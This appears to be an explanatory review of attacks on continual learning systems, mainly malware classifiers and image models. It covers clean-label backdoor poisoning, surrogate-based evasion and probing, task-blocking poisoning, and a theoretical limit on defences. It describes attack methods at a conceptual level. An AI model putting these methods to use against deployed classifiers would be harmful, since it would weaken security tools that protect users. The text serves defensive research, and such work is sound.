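# Combined attacks on continual learning systems: data poisoning, black-box probing and backdoors

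## How continual learners work and where they can be attacked

Continual learning, also called incremental or lifelong learning, trains a machine-learning model on a sequence of datasets that arrive over time, instead of once on a fixed dataset. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware classifiers use it because the material they sort keeps changing. Each update gives a new opportunity to attackers who can add files to the training data or submit inputs and see the model's outputs. They can poison the data to spoil what the model learns, plant a backdoor (a hidden rule that a particular pattern later triggers), or probe the model using only its outputs. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks one or two at a time, but a deployed system may face all three within the same year.

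### A classifier that changes every month

For example, an antivirus vendor might use a model to label program files as malicious or benign. At the end of each month, the vendor gathers new files, determines their labels, trains the model on them and ships the update to customers. Each monthly batch of files is one task.

In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) studied a learner of almost exactly this kind. They used EMBER, a public dataset that describes a million Windows programs by 2,381 features each, and split the 2018 files into twelve monthly tasks. The malware families changed quickly. Of the 913 present in January, only 551 appeared again in February, alongside 425 new ones.

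The vendor could retrain from scratch every month on its whole archive, but the archive grows quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Labels are also scarce. As *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains, a reliable label requires either an expert to reverse-engineer the file or a slow run in an isolated test machine. Vendors therefore have to choose which new files to label, and that choice affects security.

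In this example the model always classifies files as malicious or benign, but the files change, which researchers call a domain-incremental setting. In a class-incremental setting, each task adds new categories, such as new malware families, and the model must tell all of them apart. A task-incremental setting is easier because the model is told at test time which task each input belongs to.

### Forgetting, and the methods against it

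A neural network holds what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and successive tasks share most of them. Training on April's files moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the error on those files but sometimes raises it on January's. The resulting drop in accuracy on January's files, often a sharp one, is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have studied it since 1989. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) describe a dilemma between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge. Too much stability blocks new learning, while too much plasticity erases what the network learned before.

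Rahman and colleagues measured the effect of forgetting on EMBER. A model that trained on each month in turn, with no protection against forgetting, averaged 93.1% accuracy over the year. One that retrained each month on all the data so far averaged 96.4%. Criminals can exploit forgetting without tampering with the classifier or its training data, by bringing back old malware that the classifier no longer recognizes. Rahman and colleagues call this a retrograde malware attack.

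Methods against forgetting fall into three families. Regularization methods penalize changes to the parameters. Elastic weight consolidation, a classic example, trains on the sum

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the earlier tasks, and Fᵢ estimates how heavily those tasks depended on it. Raising λ increases stability but reduces plasticity. Such methods store no old examples, which suits a vendor that is not allowed to keep customers' files.

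Replay methods keep old examples in a small store called a replay buffer and train on them again alongside the new data. iCaRL fills a fixed-size buffer with representative images and classifies a new image by the nearest class average. ER-ACE computes the error on buffered and new data separately so the newest task does not dominate. Other methods replay a substitute for the data. *MalCL* (2025) trains a second network to generate imitation malware features, and some systems store a network's internal activations instead of the raw files.

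Stored examples can also limit how new data changes the model. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) compute the gradient g of the error on the new data and a gradient gₖ for the stored examples of each earlier task k. If the inner product ⟨g, gₖ⟩ is negative, the planned step would raise the error on task k, so the algorithm replaces g with the nearest vector whose inner product with every gₖ is nonnegative.

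Architecture methods add or reserve parameters. In the version that Kluss and Bunzel test, DER attaches a new feature extractor for every task and freezes the earlier ones.

How much replay helps depends heavily on the method. When Rahman and colleagues trained on the new month plus 1,000 randomly chosen old files, average accuracy reached 93.6%, and with 400,000 old files it reached 96.0%. A standard experience-replay method from image recognition reached only 70.0% with the same 400,000, far below the accuracy with no protection at all. Both methods store old files, so the second must do worse because of how it selects or mixes them. Rahman and colleagues suspect that malware families are too varied and scattered for techniques developed on images.

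None of these mechanisms distinguishes knowledge the vendor wanted from knowledge an attacker planted. A penalty on parameter changes or a frozen extractor preserves both, and a replay buffer can store poisoned files and reuse them in training for months.

### Measuring what the learner keeps

One accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that forgot January from one that never learned March. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore test the model on every task after each update and record the results in a matrix, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented one for three months of the malware classifier, in percent:

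| After the update for | January test files | February test files | March test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 96 | 90 | 85 |
| February | 92 | 95 | 89 |
| March | 86 | 91 | 96 |

The diagonal (96, 95, 96) gives the accuracy on each month just after the model trained on it, which is a rough measure of plasticity. The drop down the January column, from 96 to 92 to 86, shows forgetting. The entries above the diagonal are scores on months the model has not yet trained on.

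Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (86 + 91 + 96) / 3 = 91.0

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy when new, and averages the differences:

BWT = [(86 − 96) + (91 − 95)] / 2 = −7.0

A negative value means forgetting. A positive one means that later training helped on earlier tasks, which does happen.

Published averages are not always comparable. Rahman and colleagues average over the tasks seen so far after each update, then average those results over all the updates. For this table, that gives (96 + 93.5 + 91) / 3 = 93.5, which is higher than 91.0 because it includes the early months, when there was little to forget.

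Backward transfer can also be misleading when an attack damages plasticity. Suppose that poison in February's batch limits the February score to 80 just after training on that batch and 79 at the end, with everything else unchanged. Average accuracy falls to 87.0, but backward transfer improves to −5.5 because the February score drops by only one point. Anyone looking for attacks therefore needs the diagonal, which shows the score on each batch just after training on it, as well as average accuracy and backward transfer.

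### What each attack touches

Poisoning requires a way into the training data, and malware vendors can hardly avoid leaving one open. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pipeline. Anyone, including an attacker, can upload files to threat-intelligence platforms. A pool of antivirus engines labels the files, and vendors acquire the labeled files for training. The attacker can therefore choose the files but not their labels, and poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning.

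Availability poisoning uses this access to make the model worse overall or on whole tasks. Routine accuracy monitoring usually detects it because the damage is large, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

A backdoor hardly changes clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on files that nobody has altered, so the monitoring that catches availability poisoning is less likely to detect it. Severi and colleagues write F for the model that clean training would produce and F_b for the backdoored one. Ideally, the attacker wants F_b(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x, while F_b classifies any malicious file that carries the trigger as benign. The trigger is a particular combination of feature values, such as a certain file size together with a certain number of sections. In the clean-label version, the attacker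 plants the trigger in harmless programs, which the engines correctly label benign, and the model learns to treat the pattern as evidence that a file is harmless. Months later, the attacker builds the same pattern into malware.

In black-box probing, the attacker submits files and infers from the verdicts how the model decides, without altering the training data. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) point out in *'Security Theater'* that probes are hard to pick out because they travel through the same channel as ordinary customers' inputs, and that an accept or reject alone is enough feedback for the attacker. Malware developers often submit early versions of their code to public scanners and revise it until nothing flags it, as *Trident* (2026) recounts.

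| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker wants | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training data | Lower accuracy, overall or on whole tasks | After an update, for all users |
| Backdoor | Training data, then the input that carries the trigger | A chosen output on demand | After an update, and only when the trigger is present |
| Black-box probing | Queries | Knowledge of how the model decides | At once as information; as harm only when the attacker uses it |

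*The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno et al., 2010) sets out an older taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives the taxonomy's main axis as influence. Causative attacks alter training through the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training unchanged and use other means, such as probing. Two further axes are what the attack violates (integrity, availability or privacy) and how specific its target is.

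Under this scheme, availability poisoning is causative and probing is exploratory. A backdoor is also causative, but the attacker must control an input at the time of use as well. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. An attacker who runs the training or controls the source code can plant a backdoor without changing the training data, but poisoning is the usual route, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists backdoors as a kind of poisoning.

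The three threats overlap. Availability poisoning and backdoors are different goals that an attacker can pursue through the same access. Probing is a way of gathering information that can serve either goal, or evasion, which means altering an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it. An experiment described as combining "poisoning and backdoors" may therefore involve two goals, or it may involve a single attack described by two names.

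Continual learning makes the old division between attacks on training and attacks on a model in use even harder to apply. The division is easy to apply when training ends before use begins, but the malware vendor can train in April on files it was sent to classify in March. A probe may therefore later become a causative attack, whether or not the attacker intended it.

### One update cycle

Suppose the March model has been deployed to customers and detects an attacker's banking trojan. The attacker uploads altered copies and records which ones pass. Each verdict is a labelled example, and with enough of them the attacker can train a surrogate model, a stand-in whose parameters are all visible. The attacker then uses the surrogate to compute one fixed change that pushes malware toward a benign classification.

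*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who knows a tenth of the vendor's training files and builds a surrogate model from those rather than from queries. The attacker may add things to a program but never remove them, since removal tends to break it. On one Windows dataset, this leaves 17 of 2,381 features safe to alter.

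Yang and colleagues add the resulting change to the trojan to try to evade the current model. They also add the same pattern to harmless programs and upload these to the feed, so that the pattern acts as a backdoor trigger for the next model.

The poisoned files still have to reach the training set. In this set-up, a second model, a drift detector, scores each new file by how far it lies from the classifier's existing training data. Analysts inspect only the highest-scoring files, which then join the training data. They inspect 500 in most runs, out of 6,212 that arrived in the test month on that dataset. The attacker therefore needs the poison to look unusual enough to be selected for inspection and the trojan to look ordinary enough to avoid it.

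The release of the April model changes the conditions for every later attack, and not always in the attacker's favour. The surrogate now imitates a model that is no longer in service. This hardly matters if the backdoor worked, but otherwise the attacker has to start probing again. The March probes may also be in the feed, most of them correctly labelled as malware, so the attacker may have given the vendor information about the variants being tested.

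The replay buffer may keep some of the poisoned files, and how long they stay depends on the vendor's selection rule. Rahman and colleagues' method fills half of each malware family's places in the buffer with outliers, which would favour an attacker whose malicious files look unusual. But it picks benign files at random, so harmless programs carrying a backdoor would be no more likely to be kept than other benign files.

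A poisoned model may also help select the data it is trained on next. Huang and colleagues describe a network anomaly detector that retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after deleting whatever the current detector had flagged. Their simulated attacker added junk traffic in amounts that grew slowly enough each week to escape deletion. When the amount grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector was missing far more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to do the same damage but was harder to notice. This method, which they named Boiling Frog poisoning, works only because the learner keeps updating.

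Continuing to give weight to old data makes this kind of attack harder. Huang and colleagues report that for a simple detector centred on the average of all the data it has ever received, the number of points an attacker must control grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move it. But such a detector also adapts less and less to legitimate change, so the stability-plasticity dilemma is also a security decision for the vendor.

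### One attacker or several

The cycle above assumed a single attacker who probed to design the poison and poisoned to evade. Huang and colleagues model this attacker as choosing two procedures, one that corrupts training data and one that corrupts data at the time of use, and fitting each to the other. In this kind of attack, called coordinated co-occurrence, the order of the steps is part of the attack, and each step can make up for a weakness in another.

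A public feed also accepts data from people who know nothing of each other. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a model trained on data from several providers. A malicious provider cannot see the others' data or the model, and does not know when the vendor will use its contribution. Malware authors also have reason to act separately. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) presents a backdoor that protects only its owner's malware family. The classifier still catches everyone else's malware, which makes the backdoor harder to spot. Several criminal groups could each plant such a backdoor in the same month.

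Uncoordinated attacks can help or hinder one another. A criminal who probes a classifier that somebody else has already weakened will probably find a way past it sooner. But the owner of a backdoor needs the model to appear to work normally, and an availability attack in the same batch visibly degrades its performance. Pawlak and colleagues propose that the defender save the model before each task, test it afterwards, and return to the saved copy if the test indicates poisoning. Restoring that copy in response to an obvious attack would also remove the effects of any subtler attack in the same batch, though a backdoor planted in an earlier month would remain in the saved copy.

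The combined harm could therefore be greater or less than the sum of the separate harms, and this may depend on whether one attacker plans all the attacks or several attackers act independently, even when the kinds of poisoned files and queries are the same. Researchers who test co-occurring threats have to state which case they are simulating. If they design each attack without regard to the others, the test could badly underestimate the threat from a single attacker who learns from every update.

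## Poisoning one task to damage earlier and later learning

An attacker who controls the training data for a single task can make a continual learner forget earlier tasks or keep it from learning later ones. The same access also lets an attacker plant a backdoor, as one attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* does, but the attacks in this section only lower accuracy.

The first such attacks aimed to cause forgetting. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) made learners forget their first task by poisoning 1% to 5% of the data in two later tasks. A crude version of the attack inserts first-task images with wrong labels. On handwritten digits, 1% of such images cut first-task accuracy from 87% to 23% in a learner that replays generated images. PACOL itself keeps the labels correct and adds faint noise to the new task's images, chosen so that training on them pushes the parameters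 in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled images would. Accuracy fell only to 72%, but the noise was much harder to detect. In a related test, a filter that removed 98% of the mislabelled images caught only 8% of PACOL's. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) needs no data from earlier tasks. The attacker uses the model's parameters to reconstruct rough versions of the earlier images, then computes noise for the new task that raises the error on those reconstructions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack lowered the backward transfer of a learner using elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from −5.2 to −29.1.

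Both attacks need the model or a surrogate to compute their noise, and both target what the learner already knows. Pawlak and colleagues removed the need for access to a model and measured the damage to later tasks as well as earlier ones. Kluss and Bunzel then let the attacker choose a particular later task to block. They present this as the first work on attacks against plasticity, although Pawlak and colleagues had reported losses on later tasks a year earlier.

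### Blurring the images of one task

In Pawlak and colleagues' attack, the malicious data provider described earlier cannot see the model and so cannot optimize the poison against it. The attacker instead applies ordinary image corruptions from a public collection, including blur, noise, reduced contrast and JPEG compression, and leaves the labels correct. The main results use Gaussian blur, applied either to every class in the task or to only half of them. Blurring only half is meant to let the model tell the classes apart by sharpness without learning what the objects look like.

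The learners keep no old examples. One uses EWC. Another, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), trains on the new images and penalizes the model for departing from its old outputs on them. A third, a variant of LwF, gave similar results to LwF. The main datasets were CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100, split into a first task of 50 classes and five more tasks of ten classes each. For comparison, Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on all the classes at once, with the same images corrupted.

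On CIFAR-10, with the third task poisoned, accuracy at the end of the sequence changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Training method | Classes blurred | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | All | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| LwF | Half | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| EWC | All | +3.4 | −15.8 | +5.5 | +0.4 |
| EWC | Half | −7.9 | −3.3 | +0.9 | −3.4 |
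| Joint | All | +0.7 | −93.5 | +0.7 | −18.2 |
| Joint | Half | +0.4 | −47.4 | +0.3 | −9.3 |

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has worse consequences in continual learning than in joint training. The damage does spread further in LwF, where it reaches tasks whose data was not poisoned, while in joint training it stays within the poisoned classes. But the total damage can be greater in joint training. When all of the task's classes were blurred, the jointly trained model lost 18.2 points overall and LwF lost only 2.7.

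The bait version damages LwF more on this dataset, even though it alters half as many images. Pawlak and colleagues examined the model's predictions after such an attack. The test images were all sharp, and the model almost never predicted the class whose training images were blurred. It predicted the task's other class far too often, including for images from other tasks. The model had apparently learned to treat sharpness as evidence for that other class.

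On CIFAR-100, the two versions harmed LwF differently. Blurring every class in the fourth task lowered accuracy by about 13 points on earlier tasks but only 1.1 on later ones, so it mainly damaged stability. The bait version lowered accuracy by about 7 points on each. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, blurring every class lowered LwF's overall accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%. Using five different corruptions instead of one weakened both versions.

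The evidence for lost plasticity comes almost entirely from LwF and its close variant. With EWC, accuracy on later tasks barely fell in any test and sometimes rose. But EWC's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18.2%, where guessing would give 10%, so it had little room to fall. Accuracy was also measured at the end of training, so a loss on a later task may include some forgetting as well as a failure to learn.

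Stronger protection against forgetting shifted harm from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the weight of LwF's penalty from 1 to 10, the bait attack's damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, but its damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. One likely reason is that a learner that retains more can also forget more. LwF also relies on the new images to preserve its old outputs, and blurred images may not work well for that.

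The attacker has to corrupt nearly all the images in the chosen classes. In the bait version, corrupting 80% of them did much less damage than corrupting all of them, and below about 90% even the most severe corruption had little effect. A provider who supplies a whole task can corrupt that large a share, but someone who uploads a few hundred files to a malware vendor's monthly feed cannot.

For the damage to spread to other tasks, the learner must also have no replay buffer. With 2,000 stored images, a simple replay learner on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy on the poisoned task but almost none on earlier or later ones. Pawlak and colleagues call this protection unrealistic, because an attacker limited to one task leaves every older image in the buffer clean. If several providers were malicious, or one malicious provider supplied several tasks, the buffer might already contain poisoned images.

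### Detecting the poisoned task

Holding back some of the new data and testing the model on it reveals little here because the held-back images come from the same provider and have the same blur. The model scores reasonably well on them, and the defender does not know what score to expect from a new task.

Defence is still possible when the attacker reaches only a few tasks, unlike in the worst cases that *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses. Pawlak and colleagues look for poisoning by measuring how training changes the model. They call their measure a task vector, which usually means the difference between a model's parameters before and after a task, but their published algorithm compares activations, the outputs of the network's layers. The defender runs the task's data through the saved old model and the new one, averages each layer's activations,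 and measures the distance between the two averages. The running total of these distances across the layers forms a rising line, which is steeper for poisoned tasks. To set a threshold, the defender measures the slope on an early task assumed to be clean, repeats this with different random seeds, and takes the steepest result. The defender treats any later task with a steeper slope as poisoned and returns to the saved model.

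In tests on CIFAR-100 with LwF, this threshold detected 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of the bait attacks. Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 8% poisoned, but their percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, with one false alarm. The 60% would then be 12 attacks out of 20, which is a small sample. If 8% of tasks were poisoned, the same rates would make roughly three in ten alarms false when the attacker used bait. With each false alarm, the defender discards everything the learner gained from a clean task. A lower threshold raised detection of bait attacks to 80% but also flagged one clean task in five.

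These rates are for an attacker who ignores the detector. One who knew about it could choose a milder corruption and accept less damage.

### Blocking a task the learner has not reached

Kluss and Bunzel study an attacker who wants the learner to fail at one particular task, the victim. They call poison made for this purpose a learning blocker. In their experiments, each task contains a single class, so the learner trains on ten classes one after another.

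Two of Kluss and Bunzel's six attacks replace all the labels or images in a task with those from another task. Suppose an early task teaches the digit 2 and a later one teaches 9. In a label exchange, the attacker labels all the early images of 2 as 9. The learner forms a false idea of what a 9 looks like and has to revise it when the real 9s arrive. In an image exchange, which they call a full-tensor exchange, the attacker keeps the label 2 but replaces the images with 9s, so the learner later has to give the same images a different label. Neither attack requires access to the model, but the attacker needs the name of a future class for the label exchange and its images for the image exchange.

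The other four attacks make small changes to the pixels and leave the labels alone. The attacker trains a copy of the model and uses it to adjust each image x in repeated steps:

x ← Proj[x − ε g / ‖g‖₂]

Here g is the gradient, with respect to the image's pixels, of the copy's error measured against the other task's label. The step size is ε, and Proj brings the image back if it has moved too far from the original. Each step of this method, called projected gradient descent, makes the image look more like the other class to the model. An attraction attack keeps the resulting candidate with the lowest error on the other label, which should blur the boundary between the two classes. A repulsion attack keeps the one with the highest error. Learning such an image should require a large change in the parameters, which the learner's protection against forgetting resists.

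Each of these comes in two versions. In the coincident version, the attacker alters the victim task's images. In the preceding version, the attacker alters the images of the task before it, leaving the victim task's data clean. Only the preceding version would let an attacker sabotage learning on data that the defender has collected and checked carefully.

Kluss and Bunzel tested all six attacks on Split-CIFAR10 against DER, ER-ACE and iCaRL, poisoning one task in each run. The victim was always the next task, which gave eight pairs of tasks. They ran each pair ten times with the attack and ten times without. They also tried the two exchange attacks on the MNIST handwritten digits, against iCaRL alone, with victims further along the sequence. They report 4,480 runs in total, but their list adds up to 4,500.

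| Attack on Split-CIFAR10 | Poisoned data | Accuracy on the victim task |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | All of the task before the victim | Lower for all three learners, by up to 40 points for DER; one class was an exception for ER-ACE and iCaRL |
| Image exchange | All of the task before the victim | DER higher once and otherwise about the same; ER-ACE and iCaRL lower in part |
| Attraction, coincident | The victim task | Near zero for all three |
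| Repulsion, coincident | The victim task | Near zero for all three, with one exception |
| Attraction, preceding | The task before the victim | DER unchanged; ER-ACE slightly lower in five pairs of eight and over 20 points higher in one; iCaRL higher in five and lower in three |
| Repulsion, preceding | The task before the victim | DER lower in four pairs of eight and much higher in one; ER-ACE mostly unchanged; iCaRL higher in two and lower in one |

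On MNIST, the label exchange lowered the victim's accuracy in all 36 pairs of tasks, by as much as 62 points. The image exchange worked best when the two tasks were far apart in the sequence, and accuracy dropped by 60 points when the first task contained images from the last. It had little effect on neighbouring tasks, which may be why it barely affected the victims on CIFAR-10, where the two tasks were always adjacent.

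### How far the results support the idea of a learning blocker

The coincident attacks have the largest effects, but they show only that a learner fails on a task when the attacker has tampered with that task's data, not that poison can harm a task in advance. They would still be serious in practice, because a person looking at the images would hardly notice the changes. On average, the attacks left more than 2,600 of the 5,000 images in each task unaltered, and it is unclear why the learners could not recognize the class from those. By contrast, Pawlak and colleagues' blur had little effect until they applied it to almost every image in a class.

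The preceding attacks test the idea directly, and the results with small perturbations mostly did not support it. In several pairs, the perturbations helped the learner with the victim task. The repulsion version also reduced forgetting on average for all three learners. But both versions badly damaged accuracy on the poisoned task itself, by up to 70 points with repulsion. Attraction and repulsion may give similar results because, as Kluss and Bunzel describe them, both take the same steps toward the other label and differ only in which candidate they keep.

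The best evidence for learning blockers is therefore the label exchange, which harms a later task whose own data is clean. It is also one of the easiest attacks to notice, because every image in the poisoned task has the wrong label. Kluss and Bunzel used the software library Avalanche, which sorts and checks tasks automatically, and they needed several attempts to get around this and run the attack. A malware vendor that takes its labels from a pool of antivirus engines would be hard to attack this way. Kluss and Bunzel leave to future work the question of whether altering a small part of a task would be enough.

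Replay gave less protection against the label exchange than against blur. ER-ACE and iCaRL both keep old examples, yet both lost accuracy on the victim task after the exchange. The buffer's contents probably explain the difference. Blurred images with correct labels do not conflict with later tasks, but images of a 2 labelled as 9 do, and the learner may keep replaying them while it is trying to learn the real 9s.

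Damage to stability also depended on the learner. The image exchange increased forgetting in all three learners, by up to about 25 points. The coincident attraction attack increased forgetting in more than 60% of cases for ER-ACE and iCaRL, but not for DER, which freezes its earlier feature extractors.

The classes always came in the same order, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of the classes. Kluss and Bunzel conclude from the image exchange on MNIST that early poisoning works best, but the first task was always the digit 0, and 0 might be an effective digit to poison whenever it appears. The outlier that DER and ER-ACE share under the preceding repulsion attack may also be due to the class rather than the timing. Kluss and Bunzel did not have time to vary the order, since a full set of simulations took one to seven days.

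The label exchange was better at blocking new learning, and the image exchange was better at causing forgetting. They suggest combining the two but did not test this. An attacker cannot apply both to the same examples, because replacing a 2 with an image of a 9 and then changing its label to 9 produces a correctly labelled 9, which would teach the learner the class the attacker wants to block. The attacker would have to divide the task between the two methods or use two tasks, and neither attack has been shown to work on only part of a task.

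## When poisoning cannot be defended against: a theoretical result

The experiments above poisoned one or two tasks in a sequence. An attacker who can poison one batch can often poison later ones too, and a learner that recovers from one bad batch may not recover from a series of them. Hu and Duan's *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (ICML 2026) analyzes mathematically which kinds of repeated poisoning a learner can withstand. Its main theorem describes attacks under which no method in a large family can guarantee that the model's error shrinks to zero, however many tasks it trains on.

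### The learner and the attacker

The family consists of regularization methods. After task t, the learner chooses the parameters

w_t = argmin_w [ L_t(w) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}) ]

Here L_t is the average error on the new task's data and w_{t−1} is the previous model. The matrix H_t controls how strongly the new model is kept close to the previous one. EWC fits this form, with a separate penalty for each parameter. An extremely large H_t freezes the model, so this form also covers refusing to learn from a task.

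Hu and Duan treat poisoning as a game that the two sides play again at every task. The defender picks H_t, and the attacker picks a change η_t to the task's data:

min over H_t, max over η_t, of R_t(w_t), subject to E‖η_t‖² ≤ M

R_t is the excess risk, meaning how much worse the model does than the best single model on clean data from all the tasks so far. M is the attacker's budget for each task. The attacker knows the current model and the current dataset, which is far more than Pawlak and colleagues' data provider knew. The defence succeeds if R_t converges to zero as the number of tasks grows.

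### How poison accumulates

A small example shows what the penalty can and cannot do. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose the model is a single number whose true value is 0, and each task supplies one number x_t, which is 0 if the task is clean and 1 if it is poisoned. With squared error and a fixed penalty h, the update rule becomes

w_t = (x_t + h w_{t−1}) / (1 + h)

When h = 1, the new model is halfway between the old model and the new data. One poisoned task moves the model from 0 to 1/2. Each clean task after that halves the error, to 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.

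If the attacker poisons every second task, the error never fades to zero. It goes 1/2, 1/4, 5/8, 5/16, 21/32, 21/64 and eventually alternates between about 2/3 after each poisoned task and 1/3 after each clean one.

A stronger penalty changes the pattern but not the total harm:

| | h = 1 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Error just after one poisoned task | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Error five clean tasks later | 0.02 | 0.06 |
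| Error when every second task is poisoned | Alternates between 0.67 and 0.33 | Alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 |

With h = 9, a single poisoned task does less damage at first, but the damage lasts longer. The total error from one poisoned task, summed over all later tasks, is 1 for every h. Under alternating poison, the long-run average error is 1/2 for every h.

Defenders also have reasons other than security to choose a particular penalty. For linear regression on clean data, *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) proves that the best fixed penalty grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks. A learner tuned for a long clean sequence would therefore have errors more like those in the right-hand column, which are small but slow to fade.

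### Which attacks allow a guarantee

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. The first is how many of the T tasks the attacker poisons. An attack is frequent if this number, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed limit as T grows. The second is the budget M for the size of each change. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly or not at all. The third is whether the changes shift the average of the data. A shifted attack pulls the data in a consistent direction, while a non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero, although the attacker still chooses where to put it.

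| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence, if the learner compares consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Convergence, which a defence can speed up |

Infrequent, bounded attacks are missing from the table, but the third row covers them because an attacker with a large budget can always make small changes.

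The first two rows are Theorem 3.1. For shifted attacks, its proof uses a learner much like the one in the example. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of a true value w*, and the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. The expected error after T tasks is

E[w_T − w*] = Δ + c₁c₂⋯c_T (w₀ − w* − Δ), where c_t = H_t / (1 + H_t)

Each c_t is the share of the old model that the learner keeps, and it is the only thing the defender controls. For any choice of H_t, either the product of these shares shrinks to zero and the error approaches Δ, or it does not and part of the model's initial error remains forever, even when nobody attacks.

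A poisoned sequence with true value w* looks exactly like a clean sequence with true value w* + Δ, so any learner that adapts correctly to the clean sequence must also adapt to the poisoned one. Storing every old example would not help here, because the stored data would look the same in both situations. The defender would need information from outside the sequence, such as a batch of data that the attacker could not alter.

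Non-shifted noise defeats the learner in a different way. Averaging over T tasks reduces the variance of the noise by at most a factor of T. If the attacker's budget grows in proportion to T, that growth cancels the reduction and the error never disappears.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows only that convergence fails on some problems. In the proof, the attacker also poisons every task, although poisoning one task in a hundred would still count as frequent. When most tasks are clean, the defender can compare the poisoned ones with them, and the proof does not show how much that could help.

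A learner that fails to converge may still have only a small error. In the proof, the error approaches the size of the shift, so an attacker who makes slight changes does little harm. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, found a similar limit for a detector that updates a running average in the same way as the example. The detector accepts new data only within a fixed radius of its current centre. If the attacker controls a share ν of the data, the expected displacement of the centre never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times that radius. An attacker with 5% of the data could move the centre by only about 5% of the radius on average, even with unlimited time. This result assumes the detector keeps accepting all the clean data, but the bound is almost the same if the operator stops the attack once false alarms exceed a low limit.

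The theorem describes the long run, but an attacker may care more about speed. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who controls all the new data and wants to move the centre by three times the radius. This attacker needs about 19n poisoned points against a detector that starts with n points and averages over everything it has received, but only 3n against one that gives new data a constant weight of 1/n. The exponential protection that Huang and colleagues described for simple averages therefore depends on the learner giving new data less and less weight. In tests on real web traffic, with a detector that stored 250 requests, attackers had to replace at most 35% of the stored data to get an attack accepted.

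### Telling poison from legitimate change

In the proof, the clean tasks all come from the same distribution. Deployed learners have a harder problem because their clean data changes too. Many use a drift detector to signal when to retrain. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) argues that existing detectors measure how much the data has changed but cannot distinguish genuine changes from fake ones. An attacker can fake a change during a stable period so that the model adapts to false data, or slow the model's adaptation to a genuine change by injecting data that contradicts it.

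Filtering out unusual points works against scattered poison but not against a coherent cluster, which looks like a new kind of legitimate data. Treating everything unfamiliar as an attack would stop the cluster but also stop the model from learning anything new. The problem is worse in Yang and colleagues' malware set-up, which retrains the model on the files that look most changed.

*Online AutoML* (2026) gives some evidence that drift alarms reveal little about poisoning. Its experiments fed poisoned traffic from an Internet of Things network to several classifiers that learn continuously. One of them, a decision tree, triggered 13 alarms with no poisoning and 10 at the highest rate of label flipping. None of the alarms in the label-flipping tests fell on a poisoned sample. When the attacker added noise instead, the run with the most alarms had 24, of which one fell on a poisoned sample.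 Checking only whether an alarm fell on a poisoned sample would miss alarms that came shortly after the poison that caused them, so the true connection may be stronger. But an operator who treated each alarm as an attack would often have been wrong.

Correct labels can eventually expose poisoned data, but they may arrive too late. In fraud detection, confirming whether a transaction was fraudulent can take a long time, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it.

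### Comparing consecutive updates

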